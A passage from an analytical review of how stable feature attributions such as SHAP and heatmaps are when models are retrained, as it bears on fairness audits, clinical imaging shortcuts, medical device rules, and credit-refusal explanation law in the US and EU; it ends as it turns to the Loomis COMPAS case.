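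A feature's rank is a poor test for discrimination. A postcode with a score of 0.20 is a concern whether income scores 0.19 or 0.21. Averaging attributions over many runs, as Caraker and colleagues propose, can leave the people affected by the deployed model worse off. If that model relies heavily on postcodes and most other runs do not, the average will understate its reliance on them.

An auditor can compare outcomes by group without deciding which correlated feature gets the credit. Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 14, and neither figure changes if the auditor replaces SHAP with another attribution method. The auditor can also compare error rates by group once the loans have been repaid or have defaulted.

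Black and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can also differ in their approval rates for each group. A claim about the lender's procedure therefore still needs several runs. They warn that choosing a model on accuracy alone can even mask intentional discrimination. An outcome test would detect the resulting gap in the deployed model's decisions, whatever the developer intended.

But a gap alone doesn't show its cause, which might be the postcode, real differences in income or biased records of past defaults. Approval rates could also be equal even though the model uses a proxy, if another feature offsets its effect. The best evidence comes from both comparing outcomes by group, which shows whether there is a disparity, and changing inputs, such as the postcode on an otherwise identical application, which shows whether the deployed model responds to the suspected proxy.

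### What an outsider can do

| Step | Access required |
|---|---|
| Compare outcomes by group | Decisions and group membership, plus later outcomes for error rates |
| Change inputs, or estimate SHAP and LIME scores | Repeated queries and a sample of realistic applications |
| Compute exact gradients | A copy of the model |
| Measure variation across seeds | Training data, code, settings and computing power |
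| Compare architectures | Training data and computing power |
| Study what matters in the world | New data with outcomes, and experiments for causal claims |

An outside auditor who can only query the deployed model can still investigate what it relies on. The model's owner can manipulate explanations, so the auditor should compute them independently where possible.

An outside auditor without the right to retrain the model can't estimate the lender's flip rates directly. The auditor can ask the lender to train with an agreed list of seeds and hand over every model, or can compare successive versions as the lender updates its network, although these will differ in data as well as seed. Training models on similar public data can show whether two features tend to replace each other, but not how often they do so in the lender's own runs. Ganesh and colleagues note that training many copies of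 a large model is expensive, so cost may be an obstacle even for an auditor with full rights.

Fisher and colleagues show that an outsider can learn about a proprietary model from its predictions alone. They studied COMPAS, which scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using its public scores for defendants in one Florida county. They considered a broad class of models that predict these scores from the defendants' records and, among those that predicted well, calculated the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex. Reliance is the model's error after scrambling those features, divided by its original error, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

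That conclusion assumes that at least one of the well-performing imitations relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. This is weaker than assuming that a particular imitation matches COMPAS, but an outsider can't verify it without access to COMPAS itself. The method is also hard to extend to neural networks, where computing the range of reliance was still an open problem when the paper was written.

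## Clinical risk and diagnosis models

A radiologist may want feature attributions to help decide whether to believe a program's diagnosis of one patient. A hospital may want them to find out whether the program relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Researchers often want to use them to identify risk factors, such as the blood tests that best predict sepsis. The radiologist and the hospital are asking the previous section's audit question about the deployed model, and the researchers are asking the one about the world. A regulator that lets a manufacturer retrain its product also has to ask the third question, about what the training procedure tends to produce.

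### Recognising the hospital

*Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022) describes a well-known shortcut that Zech and co-workers found in networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Heatmaps helped show that the networks had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, for example by a metal token that staff had placed in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the hospital was a good predictor of the diagnosis.

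Suppose a dataset has 10,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 30% of the patients at the first have pneumonia, compared with 10% at the second. Three quarters of the pneumonia cases then come from the first hospital, but only 44% of the other cases do. A network that recognises the hospital and nothing else would have an AUC of 0.66. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5.)

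A network that relied on this shortcut would score well on held-out images from the same two hospitals. The pneumonia networks failed to generalise to hospitals outside the training data, which is stronger evidence of a problem than a highlighted token.

The heatmaps were useful because people can see a metal token and know that it has nothing to do with pneumonia. Other cues are harder to spot. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can predict sex and race from brain scans, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal them. A heatmap that highlights ordinary anatomy would not alert anyone to such a shortcut.

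Retraining would probably reproduce a strong shortcut. Some training runs may rely on a weaker shortcut while others may not, so even if a heatmap shows no sign of it in one version of a product, the next version may still rely on it.

### Retraining on digits and chest X-rays

Watson and colleagues tested whether attributions stay the same when a network is retrained. They used the 77,483 images with a label for oedema (fluid in the lungs) from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays. Of the labelled images, 47% were positive. They repeatedly fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a pretrained convolutional network, with different random seeds and different orders of the training images. They also trained smaller networks and a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes, on MNIST's handwritten digits. For some of the digit networks, they also varied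 the dropout rate, which is a setting and not just a source of randomness. They kept the split between training and test images fixed.

Their consistency score measures how well a simple classifier can tell two networks' attributions apart. The classifier, a logistic regression, receives the attribution for one image at a time and has to identify which network it came from. If its accuracy for a pair of networks is M, then

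consistency = 1 − average of 2|M − 0.5| over all pairs.

The consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess (M = 0.5) and 0 if it is always right. A consistency of 0.33 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 83%.

| Model | Images | Attribution method | Consistency | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 0.94 | 94% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | Digits | SHAP | 0.22 | 99% |
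| Five kinds of single network | Digits | SHAP | 0–0.07 | 95–99% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 76% |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | X-rays | SHAP | 0.34 | 81% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 76% |

The paper's abstract compares 33% for networks on X-rays with 94% for kernel methods, the family that includes support vector machines, on digits. A fair comparison uses the digits for both, and the gap there is even larger.

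The support vector machine's high score is unsurprising. Its training problem is convex, so the seed and data order should hardly affect the result, as with the logistic regressions in earlier sections. The high score doesn't show that the support vector machine relies on better evidence than the networks do, and its predictions were less accurate than theirs.

Watson and colleagues mapped the differences between two X-ray networks' SHAP scores and found some in the lungs and heart and others in the background. They suggest that the two networks had learned different spurious correlations. The background differences are a good reason to investigate, but the maps alone can't show that altering the background would change a diagnosis.

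### Why the score can be near zero for similar heatmaps

A logistic regression can combine tiny differences across thousands of pixels. Suppose each score is higher in one network than in the other by a tenth of its standard deviation across images, and that the scores vary independently. With d scores per image, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

Φ(0.1 × √d / 2).

| Input | Number of scores | Classifier's accuracy | Consistency |
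|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record | 10 | 56% | 0.87 |
| Digit, 28 by 28 pixels | 784 | 92% | 0.16 |
| X-ray, 224 by 224 pixels | 50,176 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The difference per pixel is the same in every row, and a doctor comparing two such heatmaps would not notice it. Neighbouring pixels in real heatmaps vary together, which weakens the effect, but two networks can still highlight the same parts of the image when their consistency is near zero.

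The score can also fail to detect complete disagreement. Suppose network A highlights the left lung in a random half of the images and the right lung in the rest, while network B highlights the other lung in every image. Both networks produce the same mix of heatmaps. The classifier sees only one heatmap at a time, so it can only guess which network produced it, and the consistency is 1.

Watson and colleagues also compared four networks trained on digits using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The divergence ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. This measure has a similar weakness, since a small shift can completely separate two narrow distributions.

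The same problem complicates the finding that ensembles barely helped. Averaging three networks shrinks the systematic differences between two ensembles, but it also shrinks the random variation that makes those differences hard for the classifier to detect. The consistency score can therefore stay the same while the heatmaps become more alike. Black et al. and Woerl et al. measured similarity more directly and found that averaging helped considerably. The X-ray result shows only that small ensembles still have distinguishable attributions.

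For a hospital, a better measure would be the correlation between two networks' heatmaps for the same patient.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) made that more direct comparison between networks in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-ray tasks involving pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A good map had to highlight the abnormality and change when the network's weights were randomised. It also had to be repeatable, meaning similar for two separately trained networks with the same architecture, and reproducible, meaning similar for networks with different architectures.

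Every method failed at least one of these criteria, and most did worse than baseline networks trained specifically to locate the abnormality. For all eight methods, heatmaps tended to be more alike within an architecture than between architectures. The journal version, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), recommends that developers who want to locate abnormalities train a network to do so, instead of relying on heatmaps from a classifier.

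In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) made similar comparisons for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They used 739 photographs of the back of the eye, about half from patients with glaucoma. They set aside 148 for testing, divided the rest into five folds, and trained one network per fold for each of four architectures, for a total of 20 networks.

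The researchers compared regions instead of pixels, dividing each image into six sectors of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, plus the background. A sector's score was its share of the pixels whose attribution exceeded 75% of the map's maximum. The researchers started with nine attribution methods but dropped two, including guided backpropagation, because the maps from those two changed too little when the networks were retrained with many wrong labels.

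For the VGG19 and InceptionV3 architectures, the median Spearman correlation between networks from different folds was generally between 0 and 0.25. Correlations between a trained network and one with random weights also reached about 0.25, so two trained networks of these types typically agreed no better than the most similar pairs of trained and random networks. ResNet50 and Xception networks agreed more, with some correlations above 0.5. The average correlation between architectures was about 0.125.

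These figures don't isolate the effect of the seed. Any two folds' training sets shared only three quarters of their images. Each map explained the class its own network predicted, right or wrong, so some comparisons may have involved opposite diagnoses. Counting only pixels near the maximum could lower agreement further, since a slight change in a few bright pixels can move most of the score to another sector.

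Arun and colleagues treat high repeatability as a virtue of an attribution method. Sigut and colleagues disagree, because two networks may rely on different parts of an image that contain the same information, and the method should then give them different heatmaps. This objection is sound, so a repeatability test alone can't show whether the method or the network caused a difference.

The maps were not much help to an eye specialist. In early glaucoma, the rim of the optic disc usually thins first in the lower and upper sectors on the side nearer the temple. The area most relevant to the networks' predictions was more often the background, or the sector directly towards the nose or the temple. Each of these three areas ranked first in 15–28% of cases on average, compared with the 14% expected from choosing one of the seven areas at random.

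### Findings that survive retraining

An audit can reach the same conclusion after retraining even if individual heatmaps change. Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR to detect whether a diagnostic network uses a sensitive attribute, such as the patient's sex, as a shortcut. For sex, it compares three networks: the one under test, one trained to predict sex, and one trained to make the same diagnosis from data balanced by sex.

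For each network, OSCAR ranks the regions of every image by their average attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then correlates the first two networks' rankings after removing from each whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict. A high partial correlation means that the tested network gives more weight than the balanced one to the regions that reveal sex.

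To test the method, Achara and colleagues built a set of 10,000 chest X-rays in which the patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were women and those without it were men, with only 50 exceptions. The partial correlation was 0.90–0.92 for ResNet50 and 0.76–0.80 for InceptionV3, and it fell towards zero as the researchers added exceptions. In a similar experiment with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, the partial correlation was 0.89.

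Retraining all three networks with new seeds also left the correlations stable, although the main results on seeds come from photographs of faces, not medical images. These correlations compare three rankings, so their stability doesn't show that each region keeps its rank, let alone that a patient's heatmap stays the same. The stability is still useful to an auditor, whose conclusion about the shortcut would not depend on the seed.

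Averaging over many patients probably makes feature attributions more consistent. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* also reports that the importance of brain regions was consistent across 20 training runs, each with newly sampled data.

OSCAR is demanding to use because the auditor has to suspect a particular attribute, know its value for each patient, train additional networks and align the images. Measuring accuracy separately for each group of patients is simpler and would have exposed the artificial shortcut in the X-rays, because ResNet50's accuracy was only 26% for the group on which it did worst.

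OSCAR also locates the shortcut, but this was of limited use on X-rays. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspect regions, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 26% to 30% with ResNet50 and fell from 35% to 33% with InceptionV3. On faces, the same correction raised ResNet50's accuracy for that group from 21% to 75%. The researchers suggest that cues to a patient's sex are spread over much of a chest X-ray, partly because of breast tissue, whereas cues to gender in a photograph are concentrated in parts of the face.

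### Patient records

Models of patient records usually have a few dozen named inputs, so their feature rankings are easier to compare than heatmaps. Xie and Tummala (2025), in *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics*, predicted blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes using a random forest and boosted-tree models, including XGBoost and CatBoost. The average Spearman correlation between SHAP rankings from different cross-validation folds ranged from 0.49 for XGBoost to 0.68 for CatBoost. Recent glucose readings, active insulin, the time of day and recent carbohydrates consistently ranked near the top, so some of the disagreement was probably about their exact order and less important features.

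*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement. The researchers trained neural networks to predict sepsis up to six hours before its recorded onset, using 40 variables from 40,336 intensive-care patients. For their best network, the SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.91 across folds and across runs that each left out one intensive-care unit.

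The contrast doesn't show that networks have more stable attributions than trees, because the sepsis figure covers only the ten most important features and the models had different tasks and inputs. Successive glucose readings are also easy to substitute for one another, which tends to make rankings less stable. Neither study isolates the effect of the seed, because each fold changes the training data too.

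Other stability checks may not involve retraining. Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, studied 206 children, 42 of whom needed oxygen. They randomly resampled the training cases 100 times and computed SHAP scores for a support vector machine on each resample. The same five features, including two markers of inflammation and tissue damage, were in the top five in at least 98 of the resamples. The description doesn't make clear whether they retrained the model each time. If they didn't, the result shows only that one model's average scores depend little on which children are in the sample.

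Models with stable feature rankings can also predict poorly. In Xie and Tummala's experiments on air pollution, the rankings had correlations of 0.73–0.78 across folds, but the models explained less than 10% of the variation in pollution. The sepsis network detected 75% of the positive cases, but judging from its reported scores, only about a third of its alarms were correct.

*To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. If an explanation ranks a marker of inflammation first, lowering that marker would not necessarily help the patient.

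### Can an explanation protect an individual patient?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors justified trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows where a network found evidence but not what the evidence was. If it highlights part of a lung, the network may have detected signs of pneumonia or an irrelevant texture in the same place. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia is likely to assume it detected pneumonia. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validating the model thoroughly instead, and consider explanations more useful for examining a model's overall behaviour.

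In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in ways that experts found hard to detect. The alterations reduced a commercial prototype's AUC by 8.6% without affecting the heatmap, so a doctor relying on the heatmap would have had no warning. Because the images were deliberately manipulated, the experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are in practice.

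*To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make it harder for users to recognise wrong predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, similarly warns that a persuasive explanation may increase a doctor's trust without improving her ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Defenders of explanations reply that an explanation can be useful without describing every calculation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a comparison with the ideal gas law, which ignores most of what individual molecules do but still helps people understand how gases behave.

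Comparing attributions to the gas law answers the complaint that they simplify, but attributions often can't support the kind of prediction that the gas law can. The gas law correctly predicts that halving a gas's volume at a constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can't reliably predict how a flexible model's output will change when an input changes, so a doctor would learn more by changing a test result and running the model again.

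*"Just" accuracy?* offers another reply, arguing that when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources, a fair procedure requires explanations. A patient who doesn't get a transplant may reasonably want to know the grounds for the decision, even if the model is very accurate. But an attribution can show only how one version of the model treated her case. She may also want to know why the hospital chose that model and which facts the model was allowed to use.

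### Device rules and updates

American and European medical device rules do not generally require a feature attribution for each prediction. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that many AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved use black-box models such as deep learning, and cautions against requiring after-the-fact explanations of these models.

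Transparency affects which software counts as a medical device in the United States. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A list of SHAP scores might not be enough for that review, since it leaves out the evidence behind the model and the limits of its data. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

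The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. They also have to supply information about the device's purpose, performance and remaining risks. None of this amounts to a requirement that two versions of a model have the same attributions. (The EU AI Act adds further obligations, which the next section covers.)

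EU data protection law gives patients a separate claim to meaningful information about automated decisions, though lawyers still debate what that information includes. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* quotes an interpretation that covers how the developer collected the data, which features the model did and did not consider, and what effects to expect. Most of this would stay the same if the developer retrained the model with another seed, unlike the three features ranked most important to a patient's prediction.

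Both systems also regulate updates. Under a 2022 American law, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. In the EU, changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance may need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices.

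A retrained network could pass a plan's accuracy tests and still explain its predictions for many patients differently from the old version. A manufacturer that shows attributions to doctors could therefore add a test of them to the plan. It could retrain the old version with several seeds, measure how much the attributions vary for a fixed set of patients, and check whether the new version's attributions differ from the old version's by more than that. If they do, the manufacturer should look for a cause other than the seed, such as a shortcut in the new data.

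## Credit and criminal justice risk models

Credit law requires an explanation of each prediction, which medical device rules rarely do. An American lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its specific reasons, and a person in the EU can demand an explanation of an automated credit decision. A lender that retrains its network may get different reasons for the same person, so it matters exactly what these laws require it to explain.

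### Reasons for refusal in American law

Congress added an applicant's right to the reasons for a credit refusal to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under the United States Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020), a statement of reasons is adequate only if it contains the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to indicate its principal reasons. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, it isn't enough to tell an applicant that she missed the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

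According to the CFPB's official commentary on that rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason, even one that looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

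For the applicant in the running example, a notice could list her income, debt-to-income ratio and credit history. Networks A and B would produce the same three reasons in a different order, but these rules don't require the lender to rank them, so a swap at the top of the ranking may leave the notice unchanged. A change in which features make the list is more serious, and Brunet and colleagues found such changes common on credit data even when only the seed differed.

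The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both assume a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In either case, the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. With invented figures, the two methods can disagree:

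| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Debts | 25 | 40 | 15 | 42 | 17 |

The first method ranks debts first and the second ranks income first, although both use the same scorecard without retraining. This is the reference input problem described earlier, in a legal setting. For a scorecard, the second method gives exactly the interventional SHAP scores, apart from the sign, with all applicants as the reference sample, because the points for one factor don't depend on the others. The first method amounts to using applicants who barely passed as the reference sample. Under the CFPB commentary, lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results, but a neural network has no points per factor to compare, so it is unclear how a lender would prove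 that its SHAP scores qualify.

If the lender used a credit score from a credit bureau, a different law requires it to give the applicant a second list, with up to four key factors behind that score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. This list doesn't replace the lender's own reasons. The two lists explain different models, so they can differ even if both are correct.

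### Guidance that regulators have withdrawn or replaced

Older advice on explaining credit models is often out of date. The CFPB withdrew its two circulars on complex models on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In one of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB had told lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons didn't accurately or specifically identify the real ones.

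The withdrawal may not be permanent. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as calling it "not necessarily final", though the CFPB doesn't intend to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2025)) explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, however complex the model.

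In a bigger change, an April 2026 CFPB rule (*12 CFR Part 1002*) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, where a neutral policy burdens one group more than another. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as July 21, 2026. The CFPB's summary lists no change to refusal notices.

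Under the new rule, comparing approval rates by group is still a good way to find a disparity, but the disparity no longer supports a disparate-impact claim under Regulation B. An auditor who suspects discrimination now has more reason to investigate what the model relies on and why the developer chose it. Attributions are one source of evidence, but the fairness-audit theorem implies that a ranking from one training run gives little information about a lender's whole procedure.

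The CFPB also reduced the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. Its rule of May 1, 2026 dropped the reasons for denial, which outsiders could have used to check whether a lender's stated reasons changed from year to year.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how banks validate models since 2011. Bank regulators also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, such as a network that predicts default.

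The Federal Reserve's guidance sets no enforceable standards, so it can't require a bank to test whether the reasons it gives for credit decisions stay the same after retraining, but a bank could use the guidance to justify such a test. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests interpretability measures or comparisons with other models. Retraining with new random seeds and comparing the resulting models' explanations combines these two methods.

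### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. Where a contract or consent permits such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A credit bureau can't avoid these rules by leaving the final decision to a client that "draws strongly" on its score, because the EU Court of Justice treated the score itself as an automated decision in that situation in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

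In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU clarified what the information must contain. A phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it claimed a trade secret over the rest. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the data about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. So that she could check this information, he also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule.

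The Court's standard is less technical. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

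The Court also suggested telling her how much different data would have changed the result. A lender can work this out more reliably by running its model on changed inputs than by consulting SHAP scores. A statement such as "with monthly debt payments of $1,280, we would have approved you" seems closer to the Court's suggestion than a SHAP score of +0.12.

The EU AI Act classes most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to tell the businesses that use it about its accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, how to interpret its output. Article 86 gives an affected person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. Neither article requires a ranking of features, let alone one that stays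 the same after retraining.

Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable attributions are a "known and foreseeable" circumstance that providers must disclose under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). That clause covers circumstances affecting accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording they use about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights comes from the next clause. Disclosing the instability would be sensible under either clause, but the claim that the Act requires it is their interpretation.

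The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Articles 13 and 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that include Article 13, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal didn't list Article 86, but that article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the proposal would also delay the classification rules. Anyone relying on either article would need to check the amended timetable.

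### A simulated lender with 25 models

Caraker and colleagues simulated how retraining could change the reasons given in American loan refusal notices. They generated 10,000 loan applications with eight features. Five were kinds of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) with correlations of 0.7, and the other three were uncorrelated. They trained 25 XGBoost models and compared the top reason for each of 6,602 refused applicants. The top reason varied between models for 43.2% of these applicants, and the top two reasons varied for 71.8%.

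The 43.2% appears to count every applicant for whom at least one of the 25 models gave a different top reason from the others. The chance that retraining once will change an applicant's top reason could be far lower. If each model had only a 2.2% chance of departing from an applicant's usual reason, at least one of the 25 would still give a different reason for about 43% of applicants.

The simulated data also favour instability. They include five correlated kinds of income that can stand in for one another, so rankings should flip. The same researchers found no unstable pairs among the correlated features of real Lending Club loans. The simulation also used boosted trees, so it can't show how often the reasons given for a neural network's predictions would change.

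The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which affected 10.8% of the refused applicants. A lender could avoid it by reporting "insufficient income" in both cases. The withdrawn 2023 circular would have been useful here because it addressed when a broad checklist reason is too vague. Grouping seems fair if the applicant would respond in the same way to both reasons. It would be misleading if, for example, the model penalised irregular bonuses but not low total income.

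Caraker and colleagues report that averaging the SHAP scores over models made every applicant's top reason stable, with the income features tied in 12.3% of cases. However, they mention only one set of 25 models, and testing stability properly would require comparing averages from separately trained sets.

The paper also recommends the averaged ranking for refusal notices, calling it a defensible explanation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and SR 11-7. Regulators had replaced SR 11-7 five weeks before the paper's date. The claim about the Act is doubtful for a lender that deploys one model, because Regulation B requires the notice to state factors that the lender's system actually scored, and the other models in the average played no part in the refusal.

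### Does a fixed model have only one answer?

A lender can reply that this instability does not matter legally, because the applicant is entitled to know why network A's output led to her refusal. On this view, network A's weights are fixed, and other networks that the lender might have trained are as irrelevant as other loan officers it might have hired. The legal texts support this reply. Regulation B refers to factors "actually considered or scored", and the EU Court refers to principles "actually applied".

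The reply is right about which model the lender has to explain, but a fixed model has one set of reasons only if the method and the reference sample are also fixed. The two methods in the CFPB commentary gave different reasons for the same scorecard. Estimates can also vary between calculations, as Hwang and colleagues found when they reran KernelSHAP on fixed credit models. A lender therefore needs to choose its method and reference sample in advance and use enough samples to make the result repeatable.

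A lender also has to keep the model it used to refuse an applicant. Regulation B lets a lender send a refusal without reasons if it tells the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. The lender then has 30 days to answer. Nearly three months can pass between the refusal and the explanation, and a lender that retrains monthly may have replaced its network several times by then. Reasons calculated from the current network would describe a different model from the one used to assess her application.

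Near ties are harder to resolve. If income has a score of 0.19 and the debt-to-income ratio 0.18, both are principal reasons, and the lender should list both. But if the lender stops at four reasons, a difference of 0.001 can determine whether the applicant learns about the fifth factor. The commentary allows more than four reasons, and a short list of near-tied factors would be more accurate than an arbitrary cut. The lender could also merge related factors, as long as the merged reason remained specific.

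### Acting on last year's reason

The reply is weakest when the applicant uses the reason to decide what to change. Suppose she reads that her income was too low and takes a better-paid job that requires a car. She now earns $4,000 a month, but the car loan raises her monthly debt payments to $2,000, so her debt-to-income ratio is still 50%. Network A would now give her a 0.48 probability of default, which is low enough for approval. By the time she reapplies, however, the lender has deployed network B, which puts more weight on the ratio and gives her 0.57, so she made the wrong choice even though the first notice was accurate.

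Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied this problem in networks retrained on changed data. They trained small networks on three public datasets, added random noise to the training inputs, and retrained from the same initial weights. Fixing the initial weights removed one source of variation that a lender's retraining might include. These are the results for HELOC, the home equity dataset, comparing each person's attributions before and after retraining:

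| Method | Top-five features kept, with the same sign | Same signed top three | Same signed top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 55% | 7% | 1% |
| LIME | 66% | 18% | 7% |
| KernelSHAP | 70% | 19% | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% | 90% |

With KernelSHAP, three or four of a typical person's top five features stayed on the list, but all five stayed for fewer than one person in ten. Some of the changes under LIME and KernelSHAP may be estimator noise. The lists were much more stable on the Adult income data, though with only six features they had less room to change.

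SmoothGrad was the clear exception on all three datasets, probably because the average gradient over a neighbourhood differs less between two networks trained on similar data than the gradient at a single point does. This consistency doesn't make it the best source of reasons, since a wide enough neighbourhood would give every applicant the same overall trend. Comparing different applicants within one network would show how much of the 90% is specific to the person. SmoothGrad can also miss a factor that caused the refusal if the network's output barely changes with that factor near the applicant's value.

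Meyer and colleagues also looked for ways to make the networks themselves change less. If retraining moves the weights from θ₁ to θ₂, they prove under simplifying assumptions that

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L·d/γ) + C,

where d is the total distance between the old training cases and their closest matching new ones, L measures how sensitive the first model is to its inputs, γ is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and C is a small constant. Quadrupling γ halves the first term. A second bound links the change in the weights to the change in the gradients. The proof assumes that training has a unique minimum, which neural networks generally lack, so the result is a guide to what might help and not a guarantee.

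The experiments supported this. Networks were trained on WHO health data from before 2012 and then retrained on data from all the years. The average change in the gradient was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with γ = 0.001 and 0.003 with γ = 0.01. Part of that drop may be trivial, because a heavy penalty makes the gradients themselves smaller. However, stronger weight decay also kept more of the top-five features on HELOC, which a change of scale alone would not do. Replacing ReLUs with a smoother function cut the change from 0.150 to 0.076, and continuing to train the old network instead of starting again cut it from 0.150 to 0.122.

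They advise using the smoothest network and the strongest weight decay that don't reduce accuracy. This is easy to do and could spare some applicants wasted effort. But explanations should sometimes change, for example when a lender corrects a data error that led the old network to penalise people. Stable explanations also aren't advice, so a lender that wants to help an applicant plan could tell her which realistic changes would have led to approval and how long it will honour that answer.

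### What Loomis could inspect

Criminal defendants have had a weaker claim to an explanation. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The tool's maker, Northpointe, kept secret how the tool weighted its factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process.

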